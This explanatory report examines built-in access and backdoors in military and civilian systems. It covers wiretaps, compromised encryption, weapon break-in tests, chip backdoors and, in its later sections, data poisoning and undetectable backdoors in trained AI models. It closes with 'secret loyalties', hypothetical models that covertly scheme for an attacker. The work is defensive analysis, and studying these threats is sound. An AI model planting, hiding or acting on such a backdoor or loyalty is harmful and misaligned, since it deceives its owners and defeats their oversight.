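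Encryption would have let only people with a key read the broadcast. But DJI would have had to give keys or special receivers to authorities in many countries and trust that none of them passed them to an army. A tracking signal designed for peacetime policing is hard to make safe for soldiers, so they would do better to switch it off or buy a different drone.

### Comparison of the known cases

| Case | Who the access was for | What another party did with it | Time to discovery | Strength of attribution |
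|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Police with a warrant | Observed the calls of about 100 people | 7 months | Very weak in 2007 |
| Salt Typhoon | US police and security agencies | Reached wiretap systems, among other targets | Unclear | Firm official attribution to China |
| Juniper | Unclear, possibly a US agency | Seized it by changing Q, probably to observe traffic | 3 years 4 months | Fairly credible, from unnamed sources |
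| Crypto AG | CIA and BND | No known takeover by a rival | About 25 years to press reports, 50 to full disclosure | Very strong |
| TETRA TEA1 | Unclear; ETSI cites export rules | Researchers broke it; no rival identified | About 25 years, but some officials probably knew by 2006 | Designers known, motive disputed |
| DJI DroneID | Authorities policing drones | Researchers decoded it; military use plausible | Signal publicly known; lack of encryption shown by 2023 | Designer known |

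The times range from months to decades, and an average would mean very little. The formula for discovery assumes the same chance every year, but these discoveries depended heavily on particular events. Text messages failed in Athens, Juniper happened to review its code, and a non-profit foundation paid for the work on TETRA. The times for Athens and Juniper also measure how long an intrusion lasted, whereas the time for TETRA measures how long users were unaware of a weakness.

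A more basic problem is that the table can include only discovered cases. It would make takeovers look too rare if rivals have taken over many mechanisms without anyone noticing. But it could also make them look too common, since many other mechanisms may have served only their owners, who have no reason to talk about them.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that governments and companies have built 200 access mechanisms and that rivals have taken over 40 of them, or 20 per cent. If the public hears about a quarter of the takeovers but only a twentieth of the 160 mechanisms that stayed exclusive, it will know of 10 takeovers and 8 exclusive mechanisms, and the takeover rate will appear to be about 56 per cent. If it instead hears about a twentieth of the takeovers and a quarter of the exclusive mechanisms, it will know of 2 takeovers and 40 exclusive mechanisms,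 and the rate will appear to be about 5 per cent.

The six cases show that built-in access can fall into the wrong hands, and that a mechanism is not safe just because its designer intended it for authorised users. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how likely such cases are to be disclosed. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* argues that anyone who proposes a new access system should have to show that an intruder cannot subvert it as one did at Juniper. This requirement seems reasonable for civilian encryption, where the alternative is to leave the access out. It is harder to apply to an armed drone, because leaving out the abort command is also dangerous.

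### How far a radio resembles a command system

Armies send orders over radios and encrypted links much like those in these cases. Argentina's experience in 1982 is the clearest wartime example of an enemy benefiting from intercepted messages. An intruder who breaks the encryption on a link can also send orders if the receiver, like a TETRA radio, does not authenticate each message separately.

Extra layers of protection help only if they can fail separately. TETRA users could add end-to-end encryption to compensate for a weak radio cipher, but at least one version of that encryption also had a shortened key. A military that bought its radios, encryption and abort receivers from one company could lose all three layers of protection through a single break-in at that company.

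Command systems could also be harder to take over than this equipment, because a force can design its own ciphers, keep its most important systems off public networks and restrict who may change the software. The same restrictions keep out friendly researchers. Midnight Blue could obtain a police radio and Checkoway and colleagues could buy a Juniper device, but neither group could have bought a missile's receiver.

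A rival would probably also use access to a weapon less often than an eavesdropper uses access to a phone network. An eavesdropper has to keep using his access to learn anything, and each use may leave a trace. The Athens intruders kept changing the list of phones they tapped, and the errors that exposed them began when somebody set up two more numbers. A rival who saved a stolen abort key for a war would leave no such trace, so the mechanism could stay compromised for much longer than the seven months it took to find the taps in Athens.

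## Inspections and tests of weapon systems and chips

Owners can search their equipment for ways in rather than wait for an intruder to make a mistake. Inspectors can read the code, try to break into the system, or photograph the inside of a chip. Each method can prove that a way in exists, but it can seldom prove that someone put it there on purpose. None can prove that no other way in remains, because inspectors who find nothing may have stopped too soon or looked in the wrong place.

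### Trap doors that the source code does not show

In the early 1970s the US Air Force was considering Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer, for a data centre in the Pentagon. Some users would have clearance for top secret material and others only for secret, so the software had to keep top secret material from the second group. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) reported on an Air Force study from March 1972 to June 1973. The two officers got past the system's protections by exploiting accidental flaws and also planted trap doors, their term for backdoors.

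Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, judged the software planted in Multics considerably more important than any individual flaw in the system, although they thought Multics more secure than other systems of its time. Unlike a flaw that a programmer can repair for good, planted code can reappear, because somebody who has found a way to plant it can do so again.

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, which the machine runs. A trap door that exists only in the object code is invisible to anyone reading the source, but it disappears when someone recompiles the source. Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could avoid this by altering the compiler. Most of the core of Multics was written in the language PL/1, so an altered PL/1 compiler could put the trap door back every time it translated the core, even if programmers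 recompiled the whole system.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, which is itself a compiled program. Thompson changed a compiler's source code in two ways. The first change made the compiler add a password of his choice whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The second made it insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. He then had to compile this version only once, install it and restore the original source. Anybody who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, yet every new copy of the compiler would contain both changes.

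Thompson said he had read about such a trick in an Air Force critique of Multics, but could no longer identify the document. Slashdot's *Classic Computer Vulnerability Analysis Revisited* names Karger and Schell's report as the inspiration.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a check he called diverse double-compiling. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The final product should be identical, byte for byte, to the copy that the suspect compiler makes of itself, and a hidden addition would appear as a difference. The check fails if the second compiler contains the same trap door. It also requires the source code, which arms suppliers often keep secret.

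Without such a check, an army could read all of a drone's software and find only one public key for verifying abort commands, even though the drone also accepts a second key.

### Break-in tests of American weapons

Weapon testers usually start from the outside and attack the system as an enemy would. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a detailed public account of such tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It reviewed test reports from 2012 to 2017 on weapons in the later stages of development. Nearly all the major programmes that the Pentagon tested in those years had flaws that an enemy could use to stop a mission.

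A two-person test team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The testers mostly used simple tools, some of them free on the internet. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined adversary can spend months or years on an attack. This is a fair point about a major power, but the short times still matter for a weaker enemy, who would normally lack the skill or patience for a long operation.

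Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password. Testers looked up the password online and gained administrator rights over that software. This is the closest of GAO's examples to the misuse of built-in access. The software's makers had provided the account deliberately, and the weapons' builders had left it open, probably through carelessness.

Once inside, one team watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another made a message appear on users' terminals telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A third rebooted the system, which briefly left its owner unable to use it. The operators did not suspect an attack because their system often crashed without explanation.

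Other operators also failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. On one system an alarm correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. On several others the logs recorded the attack, but nobody read them. If these had been real intrusions, the operators would have kept reporting that there were none.

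Programmes also did not always fix the flaws that assessments found. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same flaws to take control. Officials said that they had found a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor's error.

Some programme managers dismissed the tests as unrealistic because the testers received more information about the design than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this information made up for limits on the testers that no enemy faces. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. None of the tests that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. The testers' argument is stronger if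 the enemy is a capable state, which could steal design documents or capture a working weapon.

GAO's findings do not give a failure rate for weapons in service. The auditors took their examples from systems they could not name, and programmes may have repaired some flaws before the weapons reached troops. Some systems also did better than others. One kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

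The tests reveal even less about intent. A tester who gets in through an open account cannot tell from that whether somebody left it open for a foreign intelligence service.

### Official testing in 2025 and 2026

After these tests, the Pentagon applied its cybersecurity rules more widely to weapons. In May 2025, however, the defence secretary ordered cuts to the office that oversees weapon testing, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its cyber assessment programme fell from 10 posts to 5, then rose to 9, so it lost a much smaller share of its posts than the office as a whole.

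The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell 35 per cent, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some removals had ordinary causes, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Defense News points out that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm a case. Fewer tests would also make such a case harder to confirm.

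DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to use data from more sources, including contractors' own tests. These tests may reveal accidental flaws early, when they are cheaper to fix. These tests offer much less protection against a backdoor the contractor installed, as Argentina's experience with Crypto AG suggests.

The Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture is a group of military systems that supports the operations of US Cyber Command. DOT&E reported that it did not have enough data to evaluate whether the architecture could carry out its missions under cyber attack, and it repeated its advice from each of the two previous years.

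### The Army's prototype command system

More is known about the security of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) because journalists obtained an internal memo about it. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so they can share data and plan together. The defence company Anduril built the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms.

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote that the Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system should be treated as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system did not log users' actions. It also ran third-party applications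 that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes him as seeing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

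Anduril replied that the memo was outdated and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks.

These replies do not contradict Chiulli, who was criticising the controls of the whole system and the applications running on it. Those could be poor even if Palantir's part was sound, and an early prototype normally has faults. The memo is good evidence that there were ways into the system in September 2025. It does not show that an enemy used one, and without logs the Army would have struggled to find out whether one had. Vodafone Greece had a similar problem when it ran a wiretap program without the software for recording warrants.

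By August 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it.

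This quarantine is itself a way to disable software remotely. An enemy who could make a healthy application behave strangely, perhaps by feeding it odd data, might cause the Army's own software to shut that application off during a battle. Waiting for a person to approve each quarantine would reduce that danger but give a real intruder more time to spread. The Army could limit the harm by ensuring that soldiers can do without any single application for a while. Some soldiers in the exercise kept whiteboard maps as a backup for their tablets.

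Authentication has caused a similar conflict. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers in moving vehicles repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves. Commanders pushed the suppliers to let soldiers log in once and have the software run further security checks in the background. This saves time under fire, but an enemy who captures a logged-in tablet can use it unless the background checks detect the change of user.

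On July 31, the Army announced that NGC2's prototype phase had ended and that the system was ready for wider use (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called it "functional but not optimized". In October, DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reported that the new contract would first extend the system to the Pacific-oriented I Corps. III Armored Corps in Texas had already begun to receive its basic layers. The target for equipping all of I Corps is the end of 2027, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*. Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that the Army has also hired nine companies to build more applications, under contracts worth $93.6 million.

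The public evidence that the problems of 2025 have been fixed is mostly statements by the Army and its suppliers. Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences during the past year and given its findings to the developers, which is better than relying on the suppliers alone. But outsiders cannot check how many of Chiulli's concerns those assessments covered, and every new application adds code to inspect.

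### A disputed backdoor in a chip

People who test software usually assume that the chip running it works as described in its manual. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov, of the University of Cambridge, and Christopher Woods, of Quo Vadis Labs, challenged this assumption in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They studied the ProASIC3, a chip with military and civilian uses. Customers load their own circuit designs into the chip after buying it, and its security features are supposed to stop anyone else from reading or changing those designs.

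Skorobogatov and Woods examined the port that engineers use to test the chip and found commands missing from the public documentation, some of them protected by a secret key. They recovered the key by analysing faint electrical signals from the chip while it was working. They reported that someone with the key could copy the customer's design, alter it or permanently damage the chip. Because the access was part of the silicon, no software update could remove it, and owners could eliminate it only by replacing the chips.

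Microsemi, the American company that sold the ProASIC3, denied designing any feature to bypass a customer's security. It described the commands as part of an internal facility for factory tests and for investigating failed chips. The company said that it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter it on a customer-programmed chip without the customer's passcode. Customers could also choose a setting that blocked all access by passcode.

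The two sides disagreed about whether someone could use the facility on a chip without the customer's permission, and about why the maker had built it. Independent laboratories could in principle settle the first question by repeating the experiment. The motive is much harder to establish, because a maker who wanted to help a spy might build the same circuit as an honest one. Chip makers need a way to test their products, and an honest maker might leave the commands out of the manual and protect them with a key to make misuse harder.

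Some early press reports blamed China, but the experiment produced no evidence of Chinese involvement. The security consultant Robert Graham argued that the access was more likely an ordinary debugging feature. Proof of intent would probably have to come from design notes, company correspondence, a witness or an internal history like the CIA's account of Crypto AG.

An army that uses such a chip can protect itself without knowing the maker's motive. It can switch on the strictest setting, restrict physical access to the port or buy a different part. The motive matters more when the army decides whether to trust the maker's other chips.

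### Comparing chips with their design files

A factory could also add something to a chip without the designer's knowledge, since many designers send their files to an outside manufacturer. Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested a way of finding such changes in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023).

Researchers used four chips from different generations, with features described as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the chips' design files to stand in for malicious additions, because manufacturing altered chips would have been expensive. The comparison works equally well this way, since the inspectors only have to find where the file and the chip differ.

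The second team opened the chips, exposed the layer that contains the transistors and photographed it with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared the images with the files, one standard cell (a small ready-made block of circuitry) at a time. The four chips had more than 1.5 million of these cells. The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which has the smallest features.

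The software also raised about 500 false alarms. This is a small share of the 1.5 million cells, but only about 7 per cent of all alarms pointed to a real change. An expert would have to examine each alarm by hand and might struggle to distinguish dust from sabotage.

The method requires an electron microscope, trained staff and the original design files, which an army buying a commercial chip will rarely have. It also destroys the chips it examines, so the inspector has to rely on a sample. If the factory altered the pattern used to print every chip, examining one chip is a good test of them all. If somebody mixed a few altered chips into a large delivery, a small sample can easily miss them. For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the chips contain a change and that the inspectors have a 92.5 per cent chance of recognising it in each altered chip they examine. The chance that they find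 nothing in a sample of n chips is:

(1 − 0.01 × 0.925)^n

Inspectors who destroy 100 chips have about a 39 per cent chance of missing every altered copy. They would have to destroy about 320 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Some changes to a chip barely affect its visible layout. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a factory could weaken a random-number generator by changing only the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. Other researchers later found that an electron microscope could reveal such changes with suitable preparation, but an inspector has to know to look for them.

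More fundamentally, the comparison relies on the design file being correct. It would not have flagged the test facility in the ProASIC3, because the maker designed that facility into the chip and the finished chip would have matched the file. Inspectors who search a trained AI model for hidden triggers have no design file to compare it with.

### How long repairs take

A military may know about a flaw in a weapon for months before it can safely fix it. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Testing is important because a faulty patch that would be a nuisance in an email system might be catastrophic in an aircraft or a missile. Some deployed weapons also had to return to particular locations to receive new software.

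If a relevant patch came out every month and each took four months to test and install, the weapon would always be about four patches behind. A rival who read the public notes issued with each patch would have a current list of the weapon's unpatched flaws.

GAO concluded in 2018 that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of weapon systems designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity. Adding protection later costs more than building it in from the start, and connecting an old system to a new one can expose both to attack. Some weapons in service had never been tested for cybersecurity, partly because officials feared that testing would interfere with operations.

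GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon's most expensive programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability, according to Air Force Times. A chip chosen early in such a programme may be a decade old when the first weapon enters service, and the weapon may remain in use for several decades after that. If somebody finds a way into the chip during that time, the owner may have to open every weapon to replace it, if a compatible chip still exists. These long timescales give a rival more time to plan how to use a known control path, which makes the path more valuable.

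NGC2 avoids part of this delay because its suppliers deliver new software continuously. But an inspection applies only to the version examined, which frequent updates soon replace, so the Army depends on automatic scans to keep up. The scans help find known types of mistake, but a scan of the source code would miss a trap door that the compiler adds. Inspectors therefore also need to check the object code that soldiers' devices run.

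## Laboratory experiments with hidden triggers in trained models

The developers of an AI model write a program that shows it many examples and gradually adjusts its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that determine its output. They do not write out the model's behaviour line by line. A backdoor in a model is a pattern in its weights. The code that runs the model is the same with or without the backdoor, so a code review does not reveal it, just as reading the source did not expose the backdoor in Thompson's compiler.

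### A backdoor made of numbers

IAPS gives the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until its camera picks up a certain visual mark, and then malfunctions or fails to engage the target. Suppose that the drone's target-recognition model reports every tank except those with this mark. A toy version needs only two weights:

score = 2 × (looks like a tank) − 5 × (carries the mark)

Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false, and the model reports a tank when the score is above 1. A plain tank scores 2 and a marked tank scores −3, so the drone flies past the marked one. An inspector would notice the −5 immediately. In a real model, thousands of pixels pass through many layers of weights, and the mark's effect is spread across so many weights that no single one has to look odd.

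Testing the model on ordinary pictures will not reveal the trigger unless one of them shows the mark. A black-and-white square 16 pixels wide has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible patterns, so testers cannot try them all. Arms inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had an easier job because they could use neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict.

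An army might deliberately train its drones to behave in much the same way, so that they spare its own vehicles carrying a recognition panel. The panel would be part of a built-in access mechanism, but this mechanism would not be a backdoor because the users would know about it. The mechanism would also lack authentication, so an enemy who captured a vehicle could copy the panel.

### Poisoned training data

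*BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, was an early demonstration of a model backdoor. Their model classified American road signs, but mistook stop signs with a special sticker for speed limit signs. The researchers controlled the training. An outsider usually cannot, but may be able to poison the training data, as the researcher known as Pliny did with DeepSeek R1.

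Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. If a model trains on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), an attacker would have to control 260 million of them to reach 0.1 per cent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor's success depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents,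 but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Gibberish was a convenient behaviour to test because it does little harm and is easy to measure during training, but it is also very simple to learn. A model that leaves one kind of vehicle off a target list has to recognise the vehicle and still rank everything else sensibly. Souly and colleagues caution that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data. Their largest model was also much smaller than the leading ones, which according to IAPS have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. IAPS is therefore extrapolating when it suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size.

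In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely had this effect, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would probably have missed the backdoor. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They also used a short period of extra training to make a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples this required barely changed when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

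Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. In other experiments, backdoors that researchers planted at a later stage have survived safety training.

Even a trigger that only makes a model produce gibberish could serve as a crude way to remotely disable software in a command system. The software in Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example reads intercepted enemy messages, so the enemy could deliver a trigger by transmitting it. Operators would quickly see that something was wrong, but they might still lose the software when they needed it.

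Developers can filter their training data, but the filter has to be extremely accurate. IAPS considers a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents. To get 250 through, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000, which is only about 0.0003 per cent of the text. That is a thousand times as many as the attacker would need without the filter, though IAPS presents the example as a weakness of filters. The calculation assumes that the filter never discards clean text. If it discarded 1 per cent, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

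An outsider cannot be sure that a developer will collect his documents, but an insider can put examples directly into the smaller, private datasets that developers use later in training. IAPS thinks these datasets probably get less scrutiny.

An army that trains a small target-recognition model could avoid some of this risk by using its own pictures and recording who labelled them. But Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, several of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, point out in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) that good labelled data is scarce and armed forces may have to rely on open datasets.

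### What the proof of undetectability covers

Some backdoors would be undetectable by any practical search if standard cryptographic assumptions are correct. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves this and gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps the backdoor key, which lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

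Shafi Goldwasser and her three co-authors first build such a backdoor from a digital signature, which a person makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The company adds a signature check to the model. An application with a valid signature hidden in its details gets whatever answer the company wants, and all others get the normal answer. Someone who can only submit applications and read the answers has no practical way to find even one that the altered and original models would answer differently.

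This proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Digitally signed abort commands rely on the same assumption, so they would also be insecure if it were false. The guarantee is weaker against an inspector who can examine the model's internals. Goldwasser and her co-authors did not try to hide the signature check from such an inspector, who might recognise it but still could not produce a trigger without the secret key.

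They also built a backdoor that stays hidden from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. It works in a simple kind of model that answers yes or no according to the sign of a sum:

answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. The company draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random before training and never changes them, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company draws gᵢ that look random but have a hidden relation to a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which changes the model's answer from no to yes.

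The company can leave the data and the training program unaltered, because it tampers only with the random numbers. To distinguish these from untampered ones, an inspector would have to solve a lattice problem, a kind of geometric puzzle hard enough for cryptographers to use as the basis of codes meant to resist quantum computers. A similar backdoor for another simple network depends on a different assumption, that nobody can efficiently find a certain faint pattern in random-looking data.

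The result for inspectors with full access covers only networks with a single hidden layer between the input and the answer, and the random numbers in that layer stay fixed during training. Modern image and language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser et al. leave open whether this backdoor would survive further training, although they show that the signature backdoor can.

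The random-number backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who obtains an input from before and after the company altered it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A rival could then use the backdoor, much as an intruder took over the generator at Juniper. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone make a new one.

The proofs concern backdoors planted by someone who controls the training. They do not show how many real models contain a backdoor, or that every backdoor is hard to find. But they are a good reason not to assume that a supplier's model is safe because a scan found nothing.

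An owner can reduce the danger without finding the backdoor. He can provide the random numbers used in training himself and require cryptographic proof that the supplier used them to run the agreed training program. This suits an owner who only needs computing power, but it is much harder if he is also paying the supplier to decide how to train the model.

A defender can also add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers, so that a small change to the input no longer affects the result. The noise has to be larger than the change. Noise would mask a few altered pixels, but enough noise to hide a mark painted across a turret might also hide the tank.

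### Learning the attacker's rule

An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoning cannot plant a rule for separating triggers from other inputs that works reliably but is impractical for a well-equipped defender to learn. The backdoor works only if training can learn that rule from the attacker's labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can then learn it by running the same training.

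Suppose that a backdoored model misses a share m of the triggers and reacts wrongly to a share f of the other inputs. A defender who repeats the attacker's training gets a copy of the rule with the same error rates:

error = m × (share of triggers) + f × (share of other inputs)

If m is 10 per cent, f is 4 per cent and half the inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong 7 per cent of the time. The attacker can raise this error rate only by making the backdoor less reliable.

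Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. The attacker trained a model to react to the triggers, and the defender trained a separate copy of the same starting model to recognise them. Kaneko ran the same comparison on three published backdoors for ordinary text. A defender who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time.

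| Hidden rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models sorted 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Both number rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone did not protect the attacker.

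These results do not contradict the undetectability proofs, because Goldwasser's attacker plants the backdoor through the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko's defender also needs the complete model and, above all, enough labelled examples of the trigger. An army might get pictures of marked tanks only from footage of tanks its drones had already ignored, and would then learn the rule only after the backdoor had worked.

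Kaneko also tried to obtain examples without waiting for an attack. A search program used the model's weights to suggest likely triggers, and the model's reactions showed which were right. The hidden rule required one to ten particular strings of text to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than if he had known the correct labels. With three to eight, he generally needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. An attacker can therefore make a trigger harder to find by making it more complicated, but he will also need more poisoned examples to plant it.

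### Removing a backdoor from an intrusion detector

The experiment closest to military use involved an intrusion detector, software that watches network traffic and labels it benign or malicious. Høyheim and colleagues trained a small model on about 1.9 million traffic records from simulated attacks on a business network. They planted a trigger in 1 per cent of the records, using a field that limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. The highest value in this field was normally between 62 and 64, but they set it to 66 in the poisoned records and labelled all of these benign.

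The backdoored model caught 91.3 per cent of malicious traffic without the trigger but only 5.2 per cent with it. An owner who looked only at overall accuracy might have missed the problem. Adding the trigger to every record lowered accuracy only from 99.3 to 97.8 per cent, because malicious traffic made up a small part of the data.

To find the trigger, Høyheim and colleagues calculated how much each field contributed to each decision. In this type of network, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero. For any one record, the units that pass on a signal amount to an ordinary formula, in which each field has a coefficient:

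contribution = coefficient × value of the field

They then grouped records with similar contributions. All 3,233 records in one group had the value 66. An analyst would find this field's strong influence suspicious, because the field is normally a poor indicator of whether traffic is malicious.

The researchers removed the backdoor, without having to retrain the model, by setting to zero the weights that most often carried this field's value into the network when a record contained the trigger. Afterwards the model caught 90.9 per cent of malicious traffic, with or without the trigger. In a second experiment the trigger used two fields, and the model caught none of the malicious traffic that carried it. The repair raised this to 90.5 per cent, although the two groups of records were harder to tell apart.

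This is a very good result under favourable conditions. The method needs data in which the trigger appears often enough, full access to the model, and an analyst who knows which fields should matter. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves and used a single synthetic dataset. Their model had about 10,500 weights, while the largest model Souly and colleagues poisoned was more than a million times bigger. Høyheim and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from unintended behaviour the model learned from its data. The dispute over the ProASIC3 chip concerned a similar question.

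None of these experiments used a drone, a target-recognition model or software that routes orders. The drone that spares marked tanks is still hypothetical, although IAPS says simple backdoors of this kind are already technically feasible. The TrojAI programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has funded work on detecting such backdoors. IAPS wants IARPA and its military counterpart, DARPA, to start new programmes on detecting subverted models and on safely using models that may have been subverted.

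### Changes after vetting

A model that passes every test can still change before or during use. An attacker with access to the supplier's computers could replace the approved weights with a poisoned set. IAPS recommends guarding against this with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights. If anyone changes a weight, the checksum will almost certainly change too, and the owner can refuse to run the model.

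A check at startup cannot detect later changes to the model. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ROBBIN*, using small image classifiers, that an attacker can add a backdoor by altering a model's weights in memory while it is running. IAPS suggests repeating the check periodically, preferably with dedicated hardware. Repeated checks would probably be easier in a data centre than in a small drone with little spare computing power.

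A checksum proves only that the model is the one the owner approved, so it would still match if the approved model already had a backdoor. Regular rebuilding, which Feldman and colleagues recommend, would also leave less time to vet each new set of weights and give an attacker more chances to poison one.

Since no inspection can conclusively show whether a model has a backdoor, IAPS also recommends limiting what the model may do and monitoring it in use. Software could hold back a suspicious strike recommendation until a person has reviewed it. This works less well against a drone that ignores marked tanks, because the drone produces no suspicious output to hold back. A second model examining the same pictures might report the ignored tank, if it does not have the same backdoor.

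### Secret loyalties

All the backdoors in these experiments are what IAPS calls basic backdoors, which need a trigger. A drone with a basic backdoor, for example, fails to report a tank that carries a certain mark. IAPS distinguishes these from secret loyalties, in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations and makes its own plans. A command system with a secret loyalty might delay an order, leave a target off a list or give misleading advice at different times. Because it would do this without a trigger, its owner could not protect himself by finding and blocking one.

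Secret loyalties are a forecast about future models. IAPS wrote that models at the time lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for someone in this way, but might develop both in the near future. It thinks the same kinds of data poisoning could produce either result, depending on the model's capability. It also doubts that an outsider could instil anything so precise by leaving documents on the internet.

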